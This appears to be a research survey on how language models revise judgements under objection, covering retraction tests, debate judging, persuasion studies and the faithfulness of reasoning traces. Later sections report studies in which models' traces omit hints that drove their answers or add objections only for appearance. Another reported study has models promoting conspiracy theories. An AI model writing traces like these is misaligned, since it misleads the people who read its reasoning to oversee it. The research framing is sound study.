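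Warnings helped some models. When Pradhan and Goley gave the models a checklist of the exact statistical checks to make, Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on impossible statistics fell by 0.39, but its reliance on valid ones also fell, by 0.18. GPT-5.4's reliance fell by 0.22 on impossible statistics and only 0.04 on valid ones, so their description of the overall result as blanket scepticism seems too harsh for that model. However, two of the six models relied more on the impossible statistics when given the checklist, and writing such a checklist requires already knowing the flaw.

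Models also need to recognise when an objection defeats a reason but not the conclusion. Tiger did this in the Wason chat by dropping a bad reason for turning the 7 but still choosing that card, which there was a better reason to turn. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested the same skill in ten open-weight models. In their simplest task, the model must choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has it, the one with the highest score. For example, candidates A, B and C score 7, 9 and 5, and B has priority, so the answer is B. If the user then withdraws the statement that B has priority, the answer is still B, because B also has the highest score. In other versions, another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

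All ten models answered correctly at first. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay the same. Many of them seem to have dropped the conclusion just because a reason for it was withdrawn. A test containing only cases where the answer should change would have made them look excellent at revising.

Having the models write a brief explanation before their second answer raised the 46.7% to 74.5% and barely affected the other cases. The models also did worse at keeping answers than at changing them on two sets of logic problems. But they had initially solved only 53% and 63% of those problems, so some of the later errors reflect the problems' difficulty. On a fourth set, about keeping track of changing situations, they were slightly better at keeping answers than at changing them.

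Telling models to consider the remaining evidence improved their accuracy by an average of only 3.2 points across the four tasks in cases where the answer should stay the same. Fine-tuning on the task helped much more, but Park and colleagues found that the improvement carried over only weakly to other kinds of problem. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may do considerably better.

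### Two debaters against a single advocate

The most detailed evidence on how people revise their judgments comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues published in 2026. They recruited about 690 non-experts for five experiments and kept the responses of 507 after exclusions. The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules.

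Each participant first chose between two claims and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In one pair about American policy in the 1970s, the true claim was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The false claim was that it funded exploratory research and decided such flights weren't viable. Some participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each of which defended one claim in three turns of up to 100 words. Others questioned a single copy that argued for either the true or the false claim. Both groups then chose again.

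| | Debate (92 people) | Single advocate (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Right answers lost | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Right at the end | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence | 58, then 68 | 57, then 73 |

People who heard a single advocate corrected at least as large a share of their wrong answers as people who read debates (0.41 against 0.35), but their loss rate was much higher (0.44 against 0.11). They gave up right answers as readily as wrong ones, much like Model B. About half of them, roughly 40 people, probably heard an advocate for the claim they had rejected. If nobody else switched, 34 of those 40 did. The single-advocate group also became more confident than the debate group, although its accuracy had not improved.

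The loss rates are stronger evidence than the final scores. The difference in final accuracy, about 9 points, is only slightly larger than its standard error of 7.6 points, and the debate group had more mistakes to correct because its initial accuracy was lower. The difference in loss rates is 33 points, about 3.6 times its standard error. Having an opponent seems to have made people less likely to be persuaded to abandon correct answers.

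Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of reading a debate extends to other questions on the same topic. Another 89 participants read a debate on one question and then answered a different one. After the debate on supersonic policy, for example, they might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Their accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% before the debate, but the 95% interval runs from 49% to 67%, which includes the accuracy expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues take the similar final scores on debated and new questions as a sign that the benefit transfers, but with so few participants, it is quite possible that it doesn't.

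The topics suit this kind of test because roughly half the participants were wrong at first and each question has a definite answer. However, the researchers wrote the claims themselves and did not have experts check them. They also did not vary argument quality separately from the truth of the conclusions. Debaters defending true claims had real facts to cite, so the result can't show whether readers responded to better reasoning or to more plausible facts.

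### Votes, discussions and model judges

Majority voting produced the largest gains for human judges. The researchers sorted the participants into 72 groups of three and counted each group's majority answer. The members of each group had read the same debate but never met. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised the final figure to 65.3%, but that is only two more correct groups, 47 instead of 45, and is weak evidence that weighting is better.

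Discussing a debate after reading it did not improve people's accuracy. In a separate experiment, 127 people read a debate and then talked about it in small groups for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Reading the debate raised their accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%, a gain that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. During the discussion, six people switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and seven did the reverse. Everyone in a group had read the same arguments, which may have left them with little to tell one another.

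Model judges gave mixed results:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement was statistically significant, and only narrowly (p = 0.044). Gemma, a small open-weight model, became much worse.

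This does not show that people revise more skilfully than models, because whether revision improves accuracy also depends on the starting accuracy. A judge that starts at 85% improves only if its correction rate is more than about 5.7 times its loss rate, while people who start at 41% can improve even if their loss rate is somewhat higher than their correction rate. The human judges in the main debate experiment had a break-even point of about 77%. With the same two rates and a starting accuracy of 85%, they would have lost nearly 4 points, a worse result than most of the larger models had.

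To make the starting points more comparable, Carro and colleagues instructed some models to hold a true or a false general belief about each topic. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% when it was assigned a false belief, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that did not change its answer could have been following the first instruction.

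When the model judges discussed a debate in panels, they tended to follow the majority. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. Requiring the panels to agree raised that rate for minority judges to 54% and lowered the panels' accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges, each assigned at random to one of five models, but fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven copies of one model. In the mixed panels, minority judges with the wrong answer switched more often than those with the right one (27.8% against 11.1%), as should happen if arguments matter. In the single-model panels, minority judges with the right answer switched more often (16.5% against 8.6%). The judges in the mixed panels also had invented personal backgrounds, so it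 isn't clear whether the variety of models or of backgrounds made the difference.

### Agreeing with people

Another test of revision is whether a model responds to arguments as people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested this with posts from the Reddit forum Change My View. The researchers formed 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one reply marked as having changed the poster's mind and one reply to the same post without that mark. Eight models played the original poster and judged whether each reply had changed their view.

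The models agreed with the posters only slightly. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Half the replies had succeeded, so kappa here equals twice the accuracy minus 1. Kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, or accuracies of about 54% and 59%.

Models with similar overall scores made opposite kinds of mistake. In 30.9% of its judgements, GLM-4.7 rejected a reply that had persuaded the poster, and in 13.4% it accepted one that had not. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made the first mistake in 8.0% of its judgements and the second in 37.6%. People were more often persuaded by replies that brought in new material, while the models were more likely to accept replies that stayed close to the wording of the original post.

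Even perfect agreement with the posters would measure what persuaded them, not what is true, because nobody checks whether a poster's new opinion is more accurate than the old one. About 45% of the posts were mainly value judgements, which may have no factual answer to check against. On factual questions, a model that matched the posters perfectly would be swayed by every misleading argument that swayed them.

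Low agreement with the poster is not evidence of bad reasoning either, because a second human reader might also disagree, and a reply may lack the mark because the poster never read it. The models also started from someone else's opinion instead of their own, so the test is closer to predicting a stranger's reaction than to revising a belief. It is useful for developers who want to simulate people, but it can't replace a test with known answers.

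A more demanding test compares how reasons relate to conclusions in models and in people. *Künstliche Intelligenz wirkt vernünftig. Aber denkt sie wie wir?* (Veri, 2026) describes a study that Veri conducted with Gustavo Kreia Umbelino, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The study compared 60 models with 190 people who had taken part in citizen deliberations on topics including climate change, migration and land use. From 24 deliberations, the researchers selected nine in which discussion had significantly improved the coherence of the group's reasoning.

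They measured this coherence with the Deliberative Reason Index. Participants rate a list of considerations, such as worries about cost or fairness, and rank a set of policies. The index then compares every pair of participants. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives the formula as

DRI = 1 − (2/n) Σ |ρ(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) − ρ(Pᵢ, Pⱼ)|

Here n is the number of pairs of people, Cᵢ is person i's ratings of the considerations, and Pᵢ is person i's ranking of the policies. The correlation ρ is 1 when two people put the items in the same order and −1 when they put them in opposite orders. If two people have correlations of 0.6 on considerations and 0.5 on policies, the correlations differ by 0.1 and the index is 0.8. The index is also 0.8 if the correlations are −0.4 and −0.3, because the two people disagree about both to a similar degree. If two people mostly agree on the considerations (0.6)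 but their policy rankings are unrelated (0), the index is −0.2.

Only four of the 60 models reproduced the citizens' patterns in more than 60% of the tests. In an earlier comparison by the same two researchers, summarised by Flechtner, 54 models averaged 0.18 on the index and 526 people averaged 0.34. The 60-model study set a higher standard by using only deliberations that had gone well.

This is better evidence about reasoning than a forum mark, because it measures how conclusions relate to considerations. But Veri stresses that the index does not measure which opinions are correct. A group could link its considerations and policies very consistently while sharing a false belief about the climate. A model could also connect them sensibly in a way these citizens did not. The models only had to match opinions people held after deliberating, so the comparison did not test whether a model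 can revise its own opinions.

Flechtner tested revision by giving groups of five models the same kind of survey before and after a discussion. Some groups took the survey twice with no discussion in between, to measure how much their answers varied anyway. Across twelve topics, discussion with detailed instructions on how to deliberate raised the index by about 0.03 more than no discussion, compared with a rise of about 0.10 in human assemblies. The models' conversations scored almost as well as human ones for respect and justification, so grading only the transcripts would not have revealed this gap.

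At the start, the models' opinions varied about a third as much as the human groups' did, so the models had less to reconcile. In a pilot with 60 discussions, Flechtner gave the models contrasting value profiles based on real citizens' answers. The models' opinions then varied more than the humans' had, but the index still did not improve.

### Why a winning argument is not enough

Even if models can persuade people better than experts can, their success may not be a sign of good reasoning. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence that they can, from four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters,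 four of them world champions, who chose the proposals, prepared in advance and earned bonuses for success.

The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Across the first two experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

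The 48% figure corresponds to the switching rate in a revision test. We can't tell how many of the switches were corrections and how many were losses, because the proposals have no answer key and each persuader argued for only one side. A model that moves 48% of opponents towards a good policy might do the same for a bad one.

The AI systems' advantage seems to depend on how much and how fast they write, which is another reason for caution. They averaged 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to about the length and speed of the human messages, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. A judge whose verdicts depend on the amount of information would therefore reward a model for writing more. This is a problem for debate training, although giving both sides the same word limit removes some of the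 advantage.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion on questions where accuracy matters more directly. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model told to argue for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, with no consistent advantage for the accurate side. Participants rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative than those that argued against them.

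The truth did have some advantages. Arguing against conspiracies produced more large changes in belief than arguing for them, and later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments. Telling a model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. But these safeguards depend on the model's instructions and training, which a listener usually can't check.

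A developer can still use persuasive models in a revision test by having them write the bad arguments. Clumsy arguments are easy to reject, so a test that uses them proves little even if the tested model rarely gives up a right answer. The developer could ask a strong model to make the most convincing case it can for each false conclusion, in no more words than the case for the true one, and count how many right answers the tested model gives up.

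## What it would mean to internalise the practice of argument

A revision test measures how a model responds when someone objects. Models mostly work without an opponent, so developers also want them to raise and answer objections themselves. Several twentieth-century thinkers believed that people learn to do this by first talking with others.

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky (1931), in *Genesis of Higher Mental Functions*, held that every higher mental function appears twice in a child's development, first between people and then within the child. In his example, a baby reaches for something too far away, and the mother takes the outstretched hand for pointing and comes to help. The child only later uses the movement to direct someone. Vygotsky thought that reflection develops in the same way, with children first arguing with others and learning from this to reflect on their own.

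The American philosopher George Herbert Mead made a similar claim in *Mind, Self, and Society*. When the lookout in a herd smells danger, it runs and the others follow. But a man about to shout "fire" can feel in himself the alarm his shout would cause in others, so he can stop himself. For Mead, having a mind means being able to call up other people's responses in oneself like this. Applied to argument, it would mean thinking of an objection before anyone else raises it.

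The literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin wrote in *Discourse in the Novel* that "the word in language is half someone else's" until a speaker makes it their own. According to the blog post *theory dialogism* (2026), his associate Valentin Vološinov added that even silent thought, which seems to be a monologue, is part of a dialogue.

These thinkers were describing people, so they can't tell us what a language model has learned, but one of their disputes affects what we should look for. The review *Inner Speech* explains that the behaviourist John Watson thought inner speech was ordinary speech that had gradually become quieter until it was silent. Vygotsky thought instead that moving a conversation inward changes its structure and function. If Watson was right, an internalised argument should read like a debate, but if Vygotsky was, it might be so abbreviated that nobody would recognise it as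 one. A model could therefore be weighing objections without writing many of them, or write many because it has learned only the format.

### Giving and asking for reasons

The philosopher Robert Brandom offers a standard that depends less on what happens inside a speaker. In *Objectivity and the Normative Fine Structure of Rationality*, he argues that making a claim is a move in a game of giving and asking for reasons. Someone who says that a swatch of cloth is red is committed to its being coloured and can't also be entitled to say that it is green. They should also be ready to give a reason if asked. A parrot that makes the same sounds hasn't claimed anything, because it doesn't grasp what the claim would commit it to.

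People in a conversation keep track of one another's commitments and of which ones each speaker is entitled to. Brandom calls this scorekeeping. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that a language model's output can prompt human readers to keep score even though the model keeps none. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) describes the harm this can do when a claim is stronger than the speaker is entitled to make. Readers draw further conclusions from the claim, and the speaker never has to answer for those conclusions.

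### Three levels and how to test them

These ideas suggest three levels of internalised argument that a model might reach. Suppose a town relies on two backup pumps during floods. Each fails to start 10% of the time even when it has power, independently of the other. They share a power line, which floods cut 5% of the time. Asked how often both pumps will fail in a flood, a model writes this reasoning trace:

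> Each pump fails 10% of the time, so both fail 1% of the time. But they share a power line, and floods cut it 5% of the time, so I can't just multiply. The total is 5% + 95% × 1%, or about 6%.

At the lowest level, the model's text contains objections. Annotators test for this by counting the statements that challenge a particular earlier claim, such as the second sentence of the trace. A remark such as "but floods are dangerous" should not count, because it doesn't challenge any earlier claim.

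At the next level, the model's objections change its answers. To check this, the tester deletes the second sentence and everything after it, has the model answer immediately, and repeats this on many problems. If the model now answers 1%, the written objection was affecting its answer. If it still answers 6%, it may have reached that figure before writing the objection, or it may have accounted for the power line without writing it down. The tester should also insert bad objections, such as that the pumps are different colours, and check that the answer stays the same.

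At the highest level, which is the closest to Brandom's standard, the model sticks to its reasons in other contexts. The tester starts a new conversation about a hospital whose two backup generators draw on one fuel tank, which is sometimes contaminated. A model that did not simply multiply the pumps' failure rates should not simply multiply the generators' either. In a second version, the generators have separate tanks and nothing else in common, so multiplying is correct. A simple score is the share of shared-tank cases in which the model allows for a common failure, minus the share of separate-tank cases in which it does so. A model that allows for one in 90% of shared-tank cases and 10% of separate-tank cases scores 80 points, while a model that always allows for one scores zero.

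A new conversation matters because the model cannot reread its earlier text. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from dispositional ones, which persist while inactive. He suggests that in a neural network, occurrent attitudes would be in the activations and dispositional ones in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A single trace is at best evidence of an occurrent judgement. Unless the system saves notes between conversations, a reason could carry over from the pumps to the generators only through a disposition in the weights.

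Requiring perfect consistency would be too strict. Brandom allows that people sometimes fail to do what their claims commit them to and still take part in the game of giving and asking for reasons. Tests can reasonably measure how often a model contradicts its own reasons and whether it repairs the contradiction when someone points it out. *Asymmetric Communication* would not count even a perfect score as enough, because it holds that scorekeeping requires taking part in a practice whose participants hold one another accountable. A developer who wants accurate answers can use the tests without settling this dispute about what reasoning is.

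### Conversation in reasoning traces

There is good evidence that some models reach the lowest level. Besides their training experiments, Kim and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families on 8,262 problems. Another language model read each trace and marked whether it contained four conversational behaviours. The table shows how much more often the reasoning models' traces contained each one, in percentage points, after adjusting for the problem and the length of the trace:

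| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B against Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a question and answering it | +35 | +46 |
| Shifting perspective | +21 | +38 |
| Conflict between perspectives | not reported | +29 |
| Reconciling perspectives | +19 | +34 |

DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on an organic chemistry problem included an objection to its own assumption: "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene." DeepSeek-V3's reasoning on the same problem contained no self-disagreement and led to a wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote more conversationally on harder problems, so the style is not just a fixed habit.

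The marking model also divided traces into separate characters, such as a sceptical checker and someone good at spotting analogies. Kim and colleagues tested it on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed, where it assigned 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. But a trace has only one author, unlike a debate, so this test can't show that the voices are more than a way of describing the text.

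Reasoning models differ from ordinary ones in many ways, so the comparison can't show that conversation makes them more accurate. Kim and colleagues therefore tried directly changing a model's tendency to converse. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of simpler patterns called features. In an 8-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1, they chose a feature that activates on words like "Oh!" when someone expresses surprise or realisation. About 66% of the passages that activated it were conversational.

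They then added this feature to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model worked on 1,024 puzzles from the arithmetic game Countdown. Adding it raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and the model showed more of all four conversational behaviours and checked its work more often. Randomly chosen features gave much smaller gains, though conversational ones helped about 4 points more than non-conversational ones.

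This is strong evidence that the feature can affect accuracy. It is weaker evidence that the model normally depends on conversation, because suppressing the feature lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points, to 23.8%. That drop is about 1.7 times its standard error, assuming the two sets of answers are independent. But suppression clearly reduced the questions, shifts of perspective and conflicts in the traces, so the model seems to have lost much of its conversational style but little of its accuracy.

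Countdown may also be an unusually favourable test. A player who says "wait" and tries another combination has another chance of hitting the target, and can tell immediately whether it worked. On the pump problem, a model could repeatedly produce expressions of surprise without identifying the shared power line. To show that the model had reached the second level, the researchers would need to remove individual objections and see which answers changed.

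### Which behaviours go with right answers

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, asked whether the behaviours that become more common in reasoning models are the ones that accompany correct answers. They collected 15,282 traces from 15 models, mostly small ones, on six sets of questions, half of them involving images. GPT-4o marked whether each trace contained each of nine behaviours. For a behaviour b, they then calculated

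Lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent)

If 70% of the traces with a behaviour are correct and 50% of those without it, its lift is 20 points. The first three behaviours below became much more common in reasoning models, while the last barely changed:

| Behaviour | Share of traces, reasoning models | Share of traces, ordinary models | Lift, text questions | Difference within the same question |
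|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12 | +27 |
| Testing hypotheses | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1 | +5 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 25–85% | 4–28% | −14 | +1 |
| Certainty that fits the reasoning | 66% | 68% | +80 | +31 |

The shares are ranges across the sets of questions, except in the last row, which covers one set of mathematics problems. Nyandwi and colleagues conclude that training tends to amplify visible deliberation instead of the behaviours most closely associated with correct answers.

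Lift does not measure what a behaviour causes, as they acknowledge. A model may express doubt because a question is hard, or correct itself because it has just made a mistake. Suppose it answers 100 easy questions with 90% accuracy and 100 hard ones with 40% accuracy, and that expressing doubt has no effect on either figure. If it expresses doubt on 20 of the easy questions and 80 of the hard ones, it will be right on 18 + 32 = 50 of the 100 questions where it doubted and on 72 + 8 = 80 of the others. The lift of doubt is −30 points, even though expressing doubt did not lower its accuracy.

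The last column of the table removes this problem by comparing eight attempts at the same question. It covers only one model with 4 billion parameters and 250 mathematics problems, but the results differ considerably from those in the other columns. In the reasoning version of this model, expressing uncertainty is no longer associated with lower accuracy. Self-correction, one of the behaviours that training amplified, has nearly the strongest association with correct answers. The model was much more likely to be right on attempts where it corrected itself than on attempts where it didn't.

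The 80-point lift also warrants caution, because GPT-4o could see the correct answer when it judged whether a model's certainty fitted its reasoning. It may therefore have found confident reasoning less convincing when the answer was wrong. On text questions, 99.6% of the traces that it marked as having fitting certainty were correct, which is suspiciously high, because a model that is suitably unsure should still be wrong fairly often. But the mark does not simply record whether the answer was right, since GPT-4o gave it to only about 3% of the correct text answers that it considered lucky guesses. Nyandwi and colleagues call fitting certainty "confidence calibration", but it is a judgement about a single trace, so it is not calibration in the sense used for forecasts.

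Self-correction seems most useful after something has gone wrong. Among traces with at least one detected failure, those with self-correction were 39 percentage points more likely to reach the right answer. On the mathematics problems, reasoning models recovered from 41% of their flawed traces, against 18% for ordinary models. On a set of logic questions that reward quickly recognising the form of an argument, ordinary models recovered more often than reasoning models and scored higher overall (58.4% against 54.1%). A developer who rewards every model for self-correction would therefore encourage a habit that helps with some questions but wastes effort or does harm on others.

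### Right answers from invalid traces

A model can reach a right answer through an invalid step, as in the switch problem. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens, using artificial arithmetic problems in which a program can check every step. In one problem, a salt marsh contains manatees, each manatee has salivary glands and other organs, and the model must work out how many organs there are in the marsh. The program has a record of which quantities each step should use, so it can catch errors even when the arithmetic is correct. For instance, the number of manatees in the marsh happens to equal the number of glands in each manatee, so a trace that adds the first number where it should add the second still gets the right total.

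They trained a very small model, with 124 million parameters, only on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations, and then tested it on longer ones:

| Operations needed | Right answers | Right answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

On the longest problems, about half of these invalid traces could not have fooled a careful reader, since most of them were too garbled for the program to parse. The rest were well formed and free of arithmetic errors, so a reader could find the fault only by comparing them with the original problem. Nothing had rewarded the model for hiding its reasoning, but its traces became less reliable as the problems grew less like its training data. People are most likely to want to read the traces on those unfamiliar problems.

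The researchers also trained models on damaged traces. When they scrambled the words in the first 10% of each trace's sentences, accuracy hardly changed, even though none of the traces was still valid. With the first 30% scrambled, a model still solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for a model that wrote no trace. Writing can evidently help a model compute even when it is not a readable argument. But a model trained on traces belonging to other problems solved only 20%, so writing a trace did not help that model.

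Another of their tests comes closer to the third level. They kept the text of a problem but asked for a different quantity that took fewer steps to calculate. The model usually left out the steps it no longer needed. When it did include unnecessary steps, 89–97% of them came from the calculation for the original question. So some of what looked like selecting relevant reasons was a habit of computing whatever the training questions had usually asked for.

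Puduppully and colleagues distinguish validity from faithfulness. A trace is valid if its steps lead from the problem to the answer, and faithful if it describes how the model actually reached the answer. The pump trace is valid, but it would be unfaithful if the model had recognised a textbook problem, recalled that the answer was 6%, and then written an objection to make the answer look reasoned.

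There is evidence of unfaithful traces in larger models. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) reviews experiments in which models' explanations left out the factors that had driven their answers, and others in which answers stayed the same after researchers cut short or corrupted the reasoning. A study led by Yanda Chen found that when reasoning models used a hint to the answer, their traces usually did not mention it. An objection in a trace could likewise be an explanation that the model produced after a hint had already changed its answer.

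It is therefore risky to reward objections for looking thoughtful. A model could earn the reward by reaching only the first level, and its traces would then be harder to read because real objections would be mixed with ones that only look thoughtful. A safer approach is to reward accuracy and use the editing test to check whether the objections contributed to it.

### Keeping the argument outside the model

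A developer could instead keep the argument outside the model, in a record that people and other models can inspect and extend. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a system of this kind that the philosophers Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are building. Its models answer a philosophical question by searching for sources, developing arguments and examining objections. The system keeps all of this work so that later inquiries can use or challenge it. The working prototype currently covers philosophical questions about AI research, such as how much authority a laboratory should give to a system that helped design its own tests.

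Each argument in the record has premises and a separate claim about how they support the conclusion, which can itself be challenged. In the pump example, the premises are that each pump fails 10% of the time. The supporting claim is that the failures are independent, so the chance of both pumps failing is 1%. The shared power line is an objection to the supporting claim but not to either premise. If someone had already used the 1% figure to argue against buying a third pump, the record would show that this argument had lost its support too. The retraction tests showed that models often handle such withdrawals badly when they have to track them unaided.

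The prototype also uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Lean can verify that a conclusion follows from its premises, but it can't check whether a factual premise is true, such as whether two pumps share a power line.

Chang and Chang propose a similar record, TRACE, for systems that act on their conclusions. It stores each claim with its evidence, the tests it went through and what is still missing, and the system isn't allowed to save a memory or approve a plan without such an entry. They compare it to a flight recorder, don't claim that it improves reasoning by itself, and leave a full evaluation to future work. They also argue that reasoning is not in the language model at all. This is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic experiments, where writing valid traces raised accuracy on 20-operation problems from 18% to 83%.

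One advantage of a record is that someone who wants to know whether both pumps are likely to fail can judge the argument on its merits, without worrying much about how the model came up with it. Whether the record is faithful to the model's reasoning still matters to someone who wants to predict what the model will do elsewhere. The record doesn't change the model's weights, so a model could write an excellent entry about shared power lines and the next day multiply the generators' failure rates as if they failed independently.

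Records also take a lot of computation to produce. Clay reports that Pensatura already uses about 2 billion tokens a day and expects hundreds of billions by the end of March 2027. Nobody could read a record of that size in full, so people would have to rely on models to tell them which parts deserve attention. Considerations that someone can state as a premise are also easier to record than those that nobody can. An experienced engineer, for example, may distrust a pump without being able to say why. Justin Weinberg, who edits the site that published Clay's article, has a related worry about treating philosophy as a way of producing answers.

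Internalised argument is faster than consulting a record, and the model can use it in any conversation, including those where nobody has time to consult one. But if the model has absorbed a bad reason, an outsider can't find it in the weights and correct it by attaching an objection, and the developer may have to retrain the model without knowing what else will change. This drawback is probably acceptable for quick, low-stakes questions. The effort of keeping a record is easier to justify when many people will rely on the same judgement for years.

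The two approaches can also support each other. A tester could choose a recorded reason that has survived many objections, write new cases where it applies and others where it doesn't, and give them to the model in fresh conversations without access to the record. The model's score would show how far it follows the reasons in its own entries.

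## Forecasting: learning from outcomes or from discussion

Forecasting is the area where training on answers alone should work best, because all forecasts of an event can be scored once the outcome is known. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out that detailed, correct reasoning traces are difficult to obtain because people find forecasting hard, so they train on outcomes instead. If training on discussions improved forecasts even here, that would be strong evidence in its favour.

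### From a question to an update

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical training loop. The model receives a question about a future event, along with news published before a cutoff date. It makes four attempts at the question, each time writing out its reasoning and ending with a probability. A separate model with access to later news determines whether the event happened, and a scoring rule turns each probability into a reward. Group relative policy optimisation then updates the model in favour of the attempts with above-average rewards. Developers use events that have already happened, so they don't have to wait for the outcomes, but the events must be more recent than the model's original training data or it might remember them.

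Suppose the four attempts give 20%, 30%, 40% and 70%, the reward is minus the Brier score, and the event doesn't happen. The rewards are −0.04, −0.09, −0.16 and −0.49, with an average of −0.195. The 20% attempt is 0.155 above average and the 70% attempt is 0.295 below. If the event had happened, the 70% attempt would have been 0.305 above average and the 20% attempt 0.245 below, although the reasoning in each attempt would not have changed.

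A forecast that changes during a discussion has the same problem. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates at its next meeting. A colleague points out that inflation has just risen, and the forecaster lowers the estimate to 20%.

| Outcome | Brier score at 30% | Brier score at 20% | Effect of the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 0.09 | 0.04 | Better by 0.05 |
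| Cut | 0.49 | 0.64 | Worse by 0.15 |

If the true chance of a cut is q, the expected improvement is 0.05(1 − q) − 0.15q, which is positive when q is below 25%. Even if the true chance is exactly 20%, and the colleague's point therefore led to the ideal forecast, the revision will look like a mistake one time in five. The average improvement in that case is only 0.01. Distinguishing it from luck would take about 500 such revisions on independent events, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection.

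From the outcomes of thousands of questions, a forecaster can learn general habits, such as checking how often similar events have happened before. Outcomes are much less useful for judging an argument that applies to only a few events.

### Forecasters trained on outcomes

In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) used no forecasts or reasoning written by people, because these are slow and expensive to collect. Their questions came from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Two 14-billion-parameter models each wrote two forecasts per question, with reasoning, for about 9,400 questions. If an event didn't happen, the researchers ranked reasoning that ended in a 4% forecast above reasoning that ended in an 8% forecast. They then trained each model to prefer the higher-ranked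 text.

They also trained control models on the same news and reasoning but with random rankings, which carried no information about which forecasts were closer to the truth. The random rankings made no difference to one model and helped the other slightly, while the real rankings helped both significantly more. After training on the real rankings, both models roughly matched GPT-4o, a much larger model.

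Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used the negative Brier score as the reward. Their best system trained on 10,000 Polymarket questions and about 100,000 automatically generated ones. It trained on each question only once, in chronological order, because a model that returns to old questions can learn their answers. *Future-as-Label* used 5,120 generated questions and a different reward, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. It compared the trained model with the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model, which tests whether averaging out random variation would have been enough.

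| Model and reward | Test questions | Before training | Comparison | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B, ranked pairs | 2,300 | 0.221 | 0.214 (random rankings) | 0.200 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, ranked pairs | 2,300 | 0.212 | 0.212 (random rankings) | 0.197 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, Brier score | 1,265 | 0.215 | 0.202 (OpenAI's o1) | 0.190 |
| Qwen3-32B, log score | 293 | 0.247 | 0.239 (median of seven) | 0.179 |

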